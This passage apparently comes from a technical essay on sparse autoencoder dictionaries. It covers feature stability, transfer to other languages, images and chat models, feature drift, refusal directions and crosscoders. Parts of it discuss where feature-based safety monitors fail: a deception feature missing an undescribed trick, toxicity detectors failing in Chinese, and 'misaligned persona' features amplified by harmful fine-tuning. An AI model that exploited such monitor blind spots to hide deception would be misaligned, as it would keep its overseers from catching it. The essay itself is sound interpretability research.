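In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK dictionaries of 16,384 features on GPT-2. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75 per cent of the other runs, though most features reappeared in nearly every run or in almost none. This higher figure is compatible with the 30 per cent for Llama, because the model and the dictionary are smaller and the test is easier. A feature needs only one similar decoder direction in the other dictionary to count as reappearing.

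The unstable features fired less than half as often as the stable ones, and their descriptions were more often about word fragments, capital letters and punctuation. Removing unstable features hurt the model's predictions much less than removing a quarter as many stable ones. But taken together, the unstable features from one run covered much the same region of activation space as those from another. Different seeds seem to divide that region into different features.

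This removes some of the worry, since much of what one run appears to miss is present in another form. But Gerasimov and colleagues measured importance by the average effect on predictions over ordinary text. A concept that occurs once in a million tokens would barely affect that average, even if it completely changed what the model did on that one token. Analysts also read individual features and their labels, which change with the seed.

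### Is there a complete list to find?

A dictionary can only be missing features if a correct list of them exists. Paulo and Belrose point out that listing all of a model's features seems to require a single objective way of dividing the network into features. Researchers distinguish the weak view that a model represents some concepts as directions from the strong view that it represents all of them that way. Probes, steering and dictionaries have given the weak view good support. The strong feature hypothesis adds to the strong view that each direction has a meaning people can understand by itself. If that were true, a long enough catalogue of features would fully describe the model.

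Sharkey and colleagues report that the strong view is already known to be false for some models. Engels and colleagues mention circular representations in language models, where a concept lies on a loop in two or more dimensions rather than along a single line.

A model may also use a rule without having a direction for it. A chess program has to follow the rule that knights move in an L, but that rule may exist only as a pattern in the behavior of many parts of the program, with no single variable or feature that stands for it. Philosophers of mind call this tacit knowledge. A London borough without a feature is therefore a gap in the dictionary only if the model gives each borough its own direction.

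A model may represent some variables as directions whose meaning no one could find by looking at inputs. Programs often contain a counter that tracks how many times a step has run. The counter is essential to the computation but corresponds to nothing in the input. If a language model has something similar, an analyst who labels features by reading the passages that activate them will probably find it uninterpretable or give it a misleading label.

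Enlarging a dictionary can even make it worse. As Sharkey and colleagues note, a dictionary that grows without limit ends up with one entry for each data point. It would have zero error on the data it was trained on but would have learned nothing that applies to other inputs. In Olah's example of coloured shapes, such a dictionary could have an entry for every coloured shape in the sample but none for a purple triangle if the sample lacked one. Low error on the sample is therefore poor evidence that a dictionary has found the parts from which the model builds its representations.

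These doubts mainly affect the plan to rule out a behaviour by checking every feature, because that plan depends on something close to the strong hypothesis. An alarm for a known danger can work without that assumption.

### Good directions, uneven dictionaries

The evidence best fits a position between the two sides, in which a model's own directions may generalise well but dictionaries learned without labels capture them unevenly. The refusal experiment shows both in one model. A simple average over labelled instructions found the refusal direction, and removing it changed the model's behaviour. The Pile dictionary, trained on the same layer of the same model, captured that direction only imprecisely.

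Concepts that are common in the dictionary's training data and matter for many predictions tend to get entries, and those entries tend to reappear across seeds. Whether a rarer concept gets an entry depends on the choice of data, the size of the dictionary and, to some extent, luck. Analysts can use a probe to find a concept that has no entry, but only if they already know to look for it.

On the middle position, the defenders' first premise can be true while the second holds only for common concepts. Researchers can test this position on those concepts by checking whether a feature learned from plentiful English text still fires when the same concept appears in a language or medium that the dictionary data lacked. It should, because the model itself generalises across these inputs and the dictionary only needs to have found the right direction once.

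## Do features carry over to other languages and to images?

In the earlier example, an English probe worked on Korean because a bridge shifted the activations in the same direction in both languages. That alone is not enough, because Korean also shifts the activations whatever the sentence is about. Write an activation as $\mathbf{x} = \mathbf{m} + s\,\mathbf{u}$, where $\mathbf{m}$ is the average activation for the language or medium when the concept is absent, $\mathbf{u}$ is the concept's direction and $s$ is its strength. The encoder computes

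$$a_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(s\,\mathbf{e}_i\cdot\mathbf{u} + \mathbf{e}_i\cdot\mathbf{m} - t_i)$$

so a change of language acts like a change in the feature's threshold, from $t_i$ to $t_i - \mathbf{e}_i\cdot\mathbf{m}$.

Suppose that $\mathbf{e}_i\cdot\mathbf{u}$ is 1, the threshold is 0.5 and a mention of a bridge has strength 1. If $\mathbf{e}_i\cdot\mathbf{m}$ is 0 in English, the feature fires at 0.5 on sentences about bridges and doesn't fire on others. In a language where $\mathbf{e}_i\cdot\mathbf{m}$ is −0.6, it never fires. In a language where it is 0.6, the feature fires at 1.1 on sentences about bridges and at 0.1 on all others. An experimenter who tested only sentences about bridges would miss the false positives in that last language and report that the feature transfers perfectly.

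### The Golden Gate Bridge in six languages

Templeton and colleagues found a feature in their largest dictionary that fires most strongly on references to the Golden Gate Bridge. To test it in other languages, they took the first sentence of the Wikipedia article on the bridge in several languages, removed any English in brackets and gave the sentences to Claude 3 Sonnet. In all six languages they show (Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Russian, Vietnamese and Greek), this feature had a higher average strength over the sentence than any other feature in the dictionary.

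About 12 million of the dictionary's 34 million features were in use, so the right feature is very unlikely to rank first six times by luck. It can't have been matching English spelling either, because the Korean and Greek sentences spell out the sound of "Golden Gate" in their own scripts, and the Chinese and Russian ones translate the name.

However, the test covers only one feature, chosen because its meaning was straightforward, and all six sentences are about the bridge. Nobody reported what the feature did on a Korean or Greek sentence about something else, so the test doesn't measure false alarms. Templeton and colleagues offer it only as a basic check and leave a fuller investigation to future work.

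Besides, the dictionary's training data probably included all of these languages. Templeton and colleagues don't list the languages in that data, but they describe it as very similar to the mixture used to train Claude 3 Sonnet. Sonnet recognised the bridge in all six languages, so its training text almost certainly included them, and a similar mixture probably did too. Even the dictionary that Bricken and colleagues trained on the Pile had a feature for Arabic script, which it could only have learned from Arabic text.

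The six sentences are therefore probably new instances of surface forms already in the dictionary data. They are good evidence that one entry covers the same concept in many languages, which is a real kind of abstraction, but weak evidence that the entry would work in a language missing from that data.

The pairing of language and subject may still have been too rare to get its own feature. Templeton and colleagues took 100 to 200 names in each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals and foods) and compared how often each name occurred in training text with whether the dictionary had a feature for it. In the largest dictionary, a concept had a 50% chance of having a feature if it occurred about once in 12 million tokens, or slightly less often. Greek text about the Golden Gate Bridge is probably much rarer than that. If Claude 3 Sonnet represented the bridge along a separate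 direction in Greek, the dictionary would probably have missed it. But the languages share a direction, so a feature learned mainly from more common languages also covers the Greek text.

### Grammatical concepts in 23 languages

In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) tested concepts that linguists have already labelled in many languages, such as number (singular or plural), gender and tense. They compared two models with about 8 billion parameters each. Llama 3 8B learned from text that was over 90 per cent English, while Aya 23 8B was designed to cover 23 languages. For each model, Brinkmann and colleagues trained a dictionary on the middle layer's activations for 250 million tokens of the Pile.

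They then fitted a separate probe for each grammatical concept in each language, using sentences in which linguists had marked the grammar of every word. For each probe, they estimated how much every feature influenced the probe's output and listed the 32 most influential. If the model used separate features for the plural in French and in Turkish, the two lists would have little in common.

The lists overlapped by up to 50 per cent, measured as the number of features on both lists divided by the number on at least one. For two lists of 32, a 50 per cent overlap means about 21 shared features. One feature was among the most influential for grammatical gender in all 15 of the languages that have it. The overlap was largely the same in Llama as in Aya, so a model does not seem to need training data balanced across languages to share features between them.

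The lists for different concepts had much less in common, with the multilingual features for one concept overlapping with those for another by 13.9 per cent on average. This suggests that features didn't make many lists simply by firing on almost any text. Singular number and masculine gender shared 40.6 per cent, which makes sense because many languages mark both in one word, as French does with "il".

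To find out how much the shared features mattered, Brinkmann and colleagues removed them and tested the probes again. They counted a feature as multilingual if it made the list in at least two languages, which is a loose criterion because two closely related languages would be enough. Removing all the multilingual features from Llama reduced the probes' average performance to 61 per cent. Removing only the quarter shared by the most languages reduced it to 64 per cent, so those features accounted for most of the drop.

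Many features mattered in only a few languages and a small group mattered in nearly all, with the number of languages per feature roughly following a power law. The average is therefore a poor guide to whether a particular feature carries over, and an analyst has to test that feature to find out.

Brinkmann and colleagues also tested the Llama dictionary on web text in nine languages. They replaced the model's activations with the dictionary's reconstructions and measured how well the model could still predict the next token. A score of 1 means the predictions are as good as with the real activations, and 0 means they are as bad as with the layer's activations set to zero. English and French scored 0.93, Indonesian 0.92, German and Dutch 0.90, Japanese 0.88, Finnish 0.86, Turkish 0.85 and Chinese 0.81.

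These scores are more relevant than the Golden Gate result to whether features work beyond the dictionary's training data, because that data, the Pile, is mostly English. Most of what the dictionary learned works in the other languages too, but the shortfall for Chinese is about two and a half times the shortfall for English. The study did not filter other languages out of the Pile, so the scores can't show how well the dictionary would work on a language absent from its training data. A cleaner experiment would remove one language from that data, retrain the dictionary and compare the results.

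The last part of the study tested whether a shared feature also affects what the model writes. For tense, gender and number, Brinkmann and colleagues each time chose by hand the multilingual feature that was easiest to interpret. They raised or lowered each feature while the model translated between English, French, German and Turkish. In each setting, they used the probes to check 64 examples for changes in the translation, such as from present to past tense.

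One feature was often enough to make the change, and the other grammatical concepts usually stayed the same. But for some concepts a single feature often failed. The researchers had to tune the feature's strength for each concept and language, and some outputs degenerated. Some features that strongly affected a probe did not similarly affect the model's writing.

Shared features may also be biased towards English. Grammatical categories differ between languages. Finnish has many more cases than German, and related languages often give the same noun different genders. Brinkmann and colleagues think that a model trained mostly on English probably represents these categories in an English-like way. If so, a feature could fire in the right places in Finnish and still miss distinctions that Finnish speakers make.

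### Toxic text, from English to Chinese

Grammar is a favourable case for transfer because it is common in every sample and fairly well defined. Toxic language is closer to what a safety monitor would look for. In *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether a toxicity detector built on features from English text works in other languages.

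They used two versions of Google's Gemma 2 9B, a base model and one trained to follow instructions, with the public Gemma Scope dictionaries. For each text, they added up each feature's strength over all tokens and recorded only whether the total was above 1. They then trained a simple classifier to detect toxic text from these on-or-off values. They varied only the language of the classifier's training data and left the dictionary unchanged.

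The table gives the results for the base model. The first two columns of figures are F1 scores, which combine the share of flagged texts that are toxic with the share of toxic texts that get flagged. A perfect score is 1, and random guessing on a balanced set would score about 0.5. The last column shows how much the 20 most important features in the English classifier overlap with the 20 most important in the other language's classifier, using the same measure as the grammar study.

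| Language tested | Classifier trained on English | Classifier trained on that language | Overlap of top features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | 0.888 | 0.973 | 0.237 |
| Spanish | 0.768 | 0.926 | 0.212 |
| German | 0.710 | 0.945 | 0.098 |
| Chinese | 0.592 | 0.856 | 0.061 |

The Russian result would be useful in practice, but the Chinese one is not much better than guessing. The overlaps are small, equivalent to two to eight shared features out of 20. Languages with more overlap also had better transfer, and the order was the same in the instruction-trained model, but four languages are too few to establish a pattern.

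Other results from Gallifant and colleagues suggest that poorer performance of the features in Chinese is at most part of the explanation. When they repeated the comparison on text translated into English, the scores hardly changed, going from 0.592 to 0.593 for Chinese and from 0.710 to 0.708 for German. If the language itself had been the main obstacle, translation should have raised the scores much more.

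Another plausible explanation is that the datasets contain different kinds of abuse, or that their annotators used different standards for what counted as toxic. A detector trained on English insults would then fail on other kinds of toxic remarks even if they were translated perfectly. Translation can also soften or lose an insult, so this experiment does not fully separate the possible causes.

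They also trained classifiers on the model's raw activations instead of the dictionary's features. In the middle layer of the base model, these scored 0.792 in the comparison across languages, against 0.794 for the features. The two methods were similarly close in the other layers. The comparison between methods is slightly uneven because the raw version used only the last token of each text, but it gives no sign that the dictionary limited the transfer. The dictionary seems to have kept most of the information about toxicity that Gemma carried across languages.

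This fits the view that dictionaries capture common concepts fairly well. It also shows why a good feature may not be a reliable detector. Someone who tested a toxicity detector only on English and Russian could reasonably conclude that it works across languages, but would be wrong about Chinese. Gallifant and colleagues did not test languages with little training text, where the model itself is likely to be weaker, and they acknowledge this gap.

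### Programming languages

Programming languages allow sharper tests than human languages because people can usually say exactly what counts as an error in code. Templeton and colleagues found a feature that fired on a misspelled variable in a short Python program ("rihgt" instead of "right"). It also fired on the same mistake in C and Scheme, which look quite different from Python, but not in English prose. The feature stands for something broader than spelling mistakes in code, since it also fired on division by zero and on invalid inputs to functions.

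This small test is more convincing than the Golden Gate one because it includes a prose example. A feature that fired only on the odd spelling would have passed the tests in C and Scheme but failed on the walking directions.

Most of the code features the researchers examined carried over to fewer languages than the error feature did. They chose a group of features for basic elements of code, mainly because these fired on Python, and tested them on other languages. Some also fired on Java, which is related to Python, but not on Haskell, which is more distantly related. The researchers suspect that more abstract features work across more languages, but the error feature was the only concrete example they had found.

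Claude 3 Sonnet may still represent the corresponding elements in Haskell well, but use different directions for them. If so, an analyst who had labelled only the Python features would not recognize them. A concept such as "start of a function definition" can be clear to a programmer even if no single feature in the dictionary corresponds to it.

### Pictures and a dictionary trained on text

Images are a better test than other languages of whether features extend beyond their training data, because the data used to train the dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet certainly contained no images. Templeton and colleagues show the transfer from text to images with four features they had chosen for their simple meanings: the Golden Gate Bridge, brain science, famous monuments and tourist attractions, and transport infrastructure such as tunnels and ferries.

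For each of the four features, they show pictures on which it fires strongly and others on which it fires weakly. They chose the pictures by hand, mostly from Wikimedia Commons, and also had a tool that searched for pictures on which a given feature fired strongly. Pictures chosen this way are a reasonable illustration of what a feature does, but they can't be used to measure how reliably it works on pictures in general. The model-graded check of these features covered only text, and they report no comparable score for pictures.

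The result is still important, because we would not expect a dictionary that had only memorised patterns of English text to produce the right feature for a photograph of San Francisco.

### A text dictionary inside LLaVA

Chen, Gallifant and colleagues ran a less selective test in *Are SAE Features from the Base Model Still Meaningful to LLaVA?* (2024), which they describe as work in progress. LLaVA is a method for adapting a language model to accept images as well as text. A vision encoder converts patches of the image into vectors, and a projection layer converts these into vectors that the language model can process alongside words. Further training teaches the combined system to follow instructions about images.

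The researchers used a small LLaVA model built on Google's Gemma 2B. For each layer they studied, they applied a dictionary of 16,384 features that others had trained on the original text model. This tested the dictionaries both on images and on a language model that had changed since they were trained.

They used 100 pictures from each of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100, a standard collection of small photographs. For several classes, they listed the two features that appeared in the most pictures, with labels a language model had written from text. This is fairer than choosing pictures to suit a feature, because the labels existed before anyone looked at the pictures. The table shows the top feature for four classes and how many of the class's 100 pictures it appeared in.

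| Pictures of | Layer 0 | Layer 10 | Layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphins | Cooking recipes and server deployment (30) | Underwater animals and marine research (88) | Ocean animals and their habitats (77) |
| Skyscrapers | Property listings and office space (11) | Physical structures or buildings (68) | Buildings and structures (87) |
| Boys | Sports teams and community organisations (17) | Cultural or traditional clothing (87) | Clothing products (89) |
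| Clouds | Possessive pronouns (4) | Aerial activities (62) | Divine creation and celestial glory (92) |

At layer 0, where the picture enters the language model, most of the labels are unrelated to the pictures, but by layer 10 most have at least some connection to them. The dictionary learned from text alone, yet its feature for underwater animals fires on 88 of 100 dolphin pictures, which is unlikely to be a coincidence.

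The second feature on each list sometimes fit the pictures much less well. At layer 10, a feature for characters and storytelling appeared in 62 of the skyscraper pictures, and one for ageing skin appeared in 59 of the cloud pictures. At layer 12, a feature labelled "cloud computing" appeared in 89 of the cloud pictures.

In the last example, the label may be wrong rather than the feature. The researchers also tried a dictionary trained on a version of Gemma that follows instructions. Its most common feature for clouds appeared in 80 of the pictures and was labelled "the word 'cloud' in various contexts". Perhaps a picture of a cloud activates much the same direction as the word, and the passages used to write the first label were about computing. An analyst who relied on the first label would conclude that a photograph of the sky had activated a feature for servers.

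The published counts give little information about false alarms beyond an upper limit. Before making the lists, the researchers discarded any feature that occurred more than 1,000 times in the 10,000 pictures. If each picture counts once, the underwater feature appeared in at most 912 of the 9,900 pictures of other things, or about 9 per cent. Some of those would not be false alarms, because CIFAR-100 also includes whales, sharks and seals.

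However, the same filter may hide a problem. It discards features that fire on almost any kind of picture, as a feature with a large positive $\mathbf{e}_i\cdot\mathbf{m}$ would. The researchers removed these features partly because they might not have transferred properly. That makes sense when looking for good matches, but someone monitoring a deployed model would have to deal with every feature that fired. The researchers do not report how many features the filter removed.

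The researchers also trained a simple classifier to classify each picture from its features. They report that its F1 score came close to the 0.85 achieved by the vision encoder alone. Gallifant and colleagues later tried the same approach with the Gemma Scope dictionaries on PaliGemma 2, another model that takes pictures and text. They classified photographs of everyday objects, flowers and Indian dishes, and described the results as promising but preliminary.

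Successful classification is weaker evidence of transfer than the feature labels are. The classifier learns from labelled pictures which features go with dolphins, so it would work just as well if the useful feature were labelled "cooking recipes". It only needs the encoder to preserve enough information about the picture. An encoder with 16,384 random directions would probably preserve much of the information in an activation of 2,048 numbers, and the LLaVA study doesn't include such an encoder among its baselines.

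### How training brings pictures and text together

A dictionary trained on text can work on pictures because the model has already converted them into representations similar to those it uses for text. LLaVA's vision encoder comes from CLIP, a system that learned to match pictures with their captions. LLaVA's developers then trained the model on pictures paired with written instructions and answers. During that training, the loss falls when the model responds to a picture of a dolphin with the right words about dolphins.

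The language model already has a direction that its later layers use for dolphins, so training can easily reduce the loss by making pictures of dolphins shift the activations in that direction. This brings the picture's $\mathbf{u}$ close to the text's $\mathbf{u}$, so the encoder row learned from text gives the right answer for the picture without further training.

The contrast between layers 0 and 10 suggests that the projection layer only partly converts pictures into something like words. If it did the whole conversion, the labels should have made sense at layer 0. The language model's early layers seem to complete the conversion, which would also explain why the features worked best in the middle of the model.

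Anthropic has published little about how Claude 3 Sonnet processes pictures. But the model can answer questions about them, so its training must have connected pictures with text in some way. Training probably creates a similar pressure to share features between languages. A model has limited room for separate directions, and Brinkmann and colleagues argue that it is more efficient to learn the concept of a plural once than separately for each language.

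"Off-distribution" is ambiguous for the picture test because pictures were completely new to the dictionary, but the model had been trained on many of them. The test shows that a dictionary can capture connections the model has already learned, but not what happens when the model has learned none.

As an extreme case, suppose someone feeds radar readings into Gemma 2B through a projection layer with random weights. A bridge on radar would shift the activations in a direction unrelated to the direction for bridges in text. Two random directions in 2,048 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity with an absolute value of about $1/\sqrt{2048}$, or 0.02, so the feature for bridges would receive about 2 per cent of its usual signal. If the feature fired at all, it would probably be because of the average effect of radar input, so it would fire just as much without a bridge.

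A new form of deception differs from this case because it would probably occur in ordinary text that the model can already interpret. Whether a deception feature fires would then depend on whether the model represents the new form as deception. Training repeatedly rewarded the model for connecting pictures of dolphins with the concept, but it gave no such direct reward for a trick that nobody has described. The model might still recognise the trick because it resembles familiar ones, and the feature could then fire. Otherwise, the feature probably won't fire, even if it works perfectly on every kind of deception that the model does recognise.

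Researchers could test this with pictures by leaving one concept out of the training that connects pictures with text. For example, they could remove every picture of a bridge from the training data for both the vision encoder and LLaVA, keep bridges in the text, and check whether the text feature for bridges fires on photographs of bridges. They would also need photographs of other things to count false alarms. If the feature fired on bridges and rarely on other things, it would mean that the connection extends to concepts the model was never trained to connect, which is much closer to what a safety monitor would need.

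## Do features carry over from base models to chat models?

Developers fine-tune a base model to turn it into a chat model that follows instructions and refuses harmful requests, and the same training can introduce unwanted behaviour. Fine-tuning changes the model itself, whereas Korean sentences and photographs change only its input. Even a sentence from the dictionary's training data can therefore produce an activation unlike any that the dictionary learned from. If the new behaviour relies on concepts the base model already had, analysts may be able to keep using the old dictionary, but it has no entries for any new concepts that fine-tuning creates.

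### Splicing a base dictionary into a chat model

A 2024 experiment, on which Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) build in *Feature Drift*, tested this on three small models: Mistral 7B, Qwen1.5 0.5B and the first generation of Google's Gemma 2B. The experimenters trained one dictionary on the base version of each model and another on the chat version, always using the middle layer and text from the Pile. They then spliced each dictionary into the chat model, putting its reconstructions in place of the real activations, and measured the "loss recovered". This is the same kind of score that Brinkmann and colleagues used for their nine languages, with 100 per cent for predictions as good as the untouched model's and 0 for predictions as bad as with the activations set to zero. These are the results for Mistral's chat model:

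| Dictionary trained on | Loss recovered | Variance explained | Active features per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 98.85% | 60.9% | 126 |
| Chat model | 99.01% | 69.2% | 101 |

The two dictionaries give nearly the same loss, but the base dictionary leaves 39.1 per cent of the variance unexplained, against 30.8 per cent for the chat dictionary. That is about a quarter more error, even though the base dictionary uses about a quarter more features per token.

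The loss score obscures this because its baseline, setting the activations to zero, raises the loss from 1.70 to 10.37. On that scale, a dictionary that added 0.5 to the loss, five times as much as the base dictionary did, would still score 94 per cent. The experimenters called the zero baseline very unrealistic. The score also comes from the Pile, where a chat model has little occasion to refuse anything or follow instructions, so it measures little of the behaviour that fine-tuning added.

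On the chat model's own answers to about 50 instructions, the base dictionary explained 49.7 per cent of the variance and the chat dictionary 54.4 per cent. The chat dictionary explained about 15 points less on these answers than on the Pile, while switching to the base dictionary lowered the figure by only about five more. The text mattered more here than which model the dictionary was trained on. This fits the refusal experiment described earlier, where two dictionaries for one model differed only in their training data.

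These figures exclude some activations with extremely large values, mostly at the marker that opens a text and at line breaks. These activations make up less than 1 per cent of the total, but the base dictionaries reconstructed them very badly. Including them lowers the variance explained to 32.2 per cent for Mistral's chat model and to −160 per cent for Qwen's. A negative figure means the reconstruction is worse than always guessing the average activation.

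The experimenters could repair this with little extra training. They continued training the Mistral base dictionary on 5 million tokens from the chat model, and it then explained 65.4 per cent of the variance with nothing left out, compared with 69.4 per cent for a chat dictionary trained from scratch on 800 million tokens. They did not check whether the repaired features were still as easy to interpret.

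The transfer clearly failed for Gemma. Even without the extreme activations, the dictionary trained on the base model recovered only 25 per cent of the chat model's loss, and its explained variance was about −1,500 per cent. The weights of Gemma's base and chat versions were unusually different.

A follow-up project applied dictionaties trained on base models to Mistral 7B fine-tuned on mathematics and Gemma 2B fine-tuned on Python code. On the same text, the activations of the base and fine-tuned Mistral models had an average cosine similarity of 0.96. The dictionary worked almost as well on the fine-tuned model by the loss measure, though its explained variance fell from 68 to 58 per cent. For Gemma, the similarity was 0.67 and the dictionary failed again. Comparing activations may therefore be a quick way to tell whether a dictionary is worth reusing, although two models are too few to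 set a cut-off.

The follow-up also correlated each feature's strength in the base model with its strength in the fine-tuned one. The average correlation for 1,000 features was 0.96 in Mistral and 0.39 in Gemma. About a tenth of the Gemma features still had a correlation above 0.8, so some features may survive even when the dictionary as a whole stops working. All of these tests used the kind of text the dictionaries were trained on, not the mathematics or code used to fine-tune the models.

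*DLM-Scope* (2026) repeated the splicing test on Dream 7B, a diffusion language model that writes by filling in masked tokens. Base and chat dictionaries had nearly the same effect on the chat model's loss at five of the six layers tested. Their effects differed at the deepest layer, where instruction training seems to change the activations more.

### Dialogue features in Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton and colleagues trained their dictionary on the finished version of Claude 3 Sonnet, so the model stayed the same. The only difference was that the dictionary's training data lacked the "Human/Assistant" layout of the model's conversations. Several features still fired on a wide variety of prompts in this layout, one of them especially reliably. In the training data, that feature responded to dialogue in general, including lines spoken by hosts, secretaries and game characters, and to the idea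 of an assistant.

When the researchers set this feature to minus twice its maximum strength and asked Claude who it was, Claude answered that it was a person there to help, rather than an AI made by Anthropic. The feature therefore influenced the model's behaviour in a format the dictionary had not been trained on. But the dictionary's training data included plenty of other dialogue, so the new format was quite close to familiar ones.

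The researchers also asked Claude how it felt and what it was like to be Claude, and discarded any feature that also fired on a similar question about the weather. The remaining features included ones for ghosts and souls, machines that become self-aware, people doing service jobs, and people who say they are fine without meaning it. We would expect this if fine-tuning had assembled the assistant from characters in the model's training text.

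But a dictionary built without any of Claude's conversations could hardly have produced a different kind of result. If fine-tuning had also taught Claude a new concept of itself, the dictionary would have represented it using the nearest old features, just as it represented a new type of structure as a moderately strong bridge in the earlier example.

### Feature drift

Galichin and colleagues argue that fine-tuning mainly recombines old concepts. In their account, called feature drift, fine-tuning changes when and how strongly existing features fire and has little need to create new ones. They cite similar findings from other kinds of fine-tuning, including "misaligned persona" features that base models had before harmful training data amplified them.

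To test the idea, researchers trained dictionaries of 65,536 features on the base versions of six models from Google, Meta and Alibaba, at three depths in each. The models had between 2 and 9 billion parameters, and the text came from SlimPajama, a public corpus. Testing the dictionaries on chatbot conversations instead, still with the base model, raised the unexplained variance by about 5 per cent. Switching to the chat model added another 2 to 3 per cent. Overall, the base dictionaries did about 9 per cent worse than dictionaries trained on the chat models and their conversations.

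The Qwen models showed hardly any loss, which Galichin and colleagues attribute to the large amount of conversation in the base models' training data. The overall comparison probably favors the base dictionaries, because they were trained on four times as many tokens as the chat dictionaries.

Reconstruction alone doesn't show whether features have drifted, since it might work simply because fine-tuning barely changed the activations. So Galichin and colleagues ran the same text through both versions of each model and kept only the tokens where the two activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9. This left roughly 13 to 17 per cent of tokens, depending on the layer. They then computed the ratio

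$$\frac{\|\mathbf{x}_{\text{chat}}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}_{\text{chat}}\|^2}{\|\mathbf{x}_{\text{chat}}-\mathbf{x}_{\text{base}}\|^2}$$

averaging the top and the bottom over tokens. It compares the base dictionary's error on the chat activation with the size of the change that fine-tuning made. The ratio came out between 0.3 and 0.7, which means that the reconstructions were closer to the chat activations than the base activations were.

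They also divided the number of features that fired in both versions by the number that fired in at least one, and got between 0.1 and 0.5. Each activation has 100 active features in these dictionaries, so the two versions shared about 18 to 67 of them.

These numbers fit feature drift but don't rule out new concepts. The overlap is low partly because the activations were selected for differing a lot, and such activations usually fire different features. At a ratio of 0.7, the dictionary's error is 70% as large as the change it is supposed to explain, so the error could contain a new concept. A dictionary may also rebuild part of a new concept from old directions.

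The paper's case study is refusal in Gemma 2 2B. Galichin and colleagues computed the refusal direction as in the earlier experiment. For both the chat model and the base model, they used the same base dictionary to list the 64 features with the largest increase in firing from harmless to harmful instructions. Only five features were on both lists. For each list, they then looked for the combination of feature directions that came closest to the refusal direction, allowing only positive weights.

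For the causal test, they removed each combined direction from the chat model while it answered 100 harmful requests. In a separate run, they added each direction while the model answered 100 harmless requests.

| Features chosen from | Cosine similarity to refusal direction | Safe answers to harmful requests, direction removed | Refusals of harmless requests, direction added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat model | 0.51 | about 10% | about 50% |
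| Base model | 0.34 | about 70% | under 5% |

When no features were removed, all of the chat model's answers to the harmful requests were safe. The features that respond to harmful instructions in the chat model therefore do much more to control refusal than those that respond to them in the base model, although both sets come from the base dictionary. This is the paper's best evidence that fine-tuning repurposed existing directions.

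It is weaker evidence that refusal consists of nothing else. A cosine of 0.51 means the 64 features together account for only about a quarter of the refusal direction's squared length, and the best single feature had a cosine of just 0.10. Removing the combined direction should leave most of an activation's component along the true refusal direction, yet it stopped refusals about as well as removing the true direction did. Perhaps removing the combined direction also removes other things refusal depends on, such as the model's representation of a request as harmful.

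The chat model also received its instructions in its usual chat layout, while the base model received them as plain text followed by a line break, so some of the apparent drift may come from the layout. The researchers needed labelled harmful instructions to find these features at all, and an analyst browsing the base dictionary would not have found an entry for refusal.

### What drift does to an old label

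A feature's label can become wrong after fine-tuning even if the feature itself stays the same. Its encoder row, threshold and direction are part of the dictionary, which hasn't been retrained. But fine-tuning changes the activation that the model's earlier layers produce for a given text, so the feature may fire on different texts than before.

Suppose analysts labelled a feature "weapons" because it fires on words such as "bomb" in the base model. The feature fires when the activation's product with the encoder row exceeds 0.5. That product is 0.9 on those words but only 0.1 at the end of a request. Fine-tuning then teaches the model to refuse many kinds of request, possibly by strengthening the same direction at the end of all of them. If the product there rises to 0.8, the feature also fires at the end of a request for racist jokes, and an analyst who trusts the old label will wrongly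 report that the request mentions weapons.

The later layers can change as well. They might use the direction to start a refusal where they previously used it to predict words about explosions. In that case, the old label could still describe the inputs correctly but not the feature's effect on the output.

Analysts who reuse a dictionary therefore need to look at new examples from the chat model and repeat their steering tests. This partly revives the critics' objection, because even if the dictionary has the right entry, its new label will be right only if the new examples cover the situations where the feature now fires. Galichin and colleagues suggest monitoring drift as an early warning. Analysts could do this without correct labels by checking which features fire much more or less often than before, but they would still have to run the models on text where the difference appears.

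### Searching for features that only the chat model has

A base dictionary can describe a chat model only in old terms. A crosscoder, by contrast, learns one dictionary for both models at once and so has a chance of finding new features. For each token, it takes the activations of the base and chat models at the same layer and computes a single strength for each feature:

$$a_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(\mathbf{e}_i^{\text{base}}\cdot\mathbf{x}^{\text{base}} + \mathbf{e}_i^{\text{chat}}\cdot\mathbf{x}^{\text{chat}} - t_i)$$

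Each feature has two directions, $\mathbf{d}_i^{\text{base}}$ and $\mathbf{d}_i^{\text{chat}}$, which the crosscoder uses to rebuild the base and chat activations. If a feature helps to rebuild only the chat activation, training should shrink its base direction to zero. Early users of the method therefore interpreted features with a near-zero base direction as concepts that fine-tuning had introduced.

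Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) showed in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* that most of these supposed discoveries were false. They trained two crosscoders on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, using a mixture of web text and chatbot conversations. One had the usual sparsity penalty, which for two models is $\lambda a_i(\|\mathbf{d}_i^{\text{base}}\| + \|\mathbf{d}_i^{\text{chat}}\|)$. The other used BatchTopK, which keeps a fixed average number of active features per token and doesn't penalise the length of the directions. Each had 73,728 features, some of which fell between the categories in the table.

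| Category | Usual penalty | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Base-only | 1,437 | 5 |
| Shared | 53,569 | 62,373 |
| Chat-only | 3,176 | 134 |

Minder and colleagues identified two ways in which the usual penalty creates false chat-only features. The first is shrinkage. In a simplified case, let a feature have strength 1, let its concept contribute a vector of length $g$ to the base activation, and let the crosscoder give it a base direction of length $b$. The part of the loss that depends on $b$ is

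$$(g-b)^2 + \lambda b$$

which is lowest at $b = g - \lambda/2$, or at $b = 0$ if $g$ is less than $\lambda/2$. With $\lambda = 0.5$, a concept that contributes 0.2 to the base model and 1 to the chat model gets a base direction of length zero and a chat direction of length 0.75. It looks new, although the base model had a weaker version of it all along.

The other problem is that the penalty stays the same if a shared feature splits into a base-only and a chat-only feature that fire on the same tokens, because it only sums the lengths. BatchTopK discourages the split because it limits how many features can be active, and the two features take up two places instead of one.

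Minder and colleagues checked each chat-only feature by measuring how well its direction and firing pattern could also account for the base model's activations. Most of the 3,176 features from the usual crosscoder failed this check, while most of the 134 from the BatchTopK crosscoder passed.

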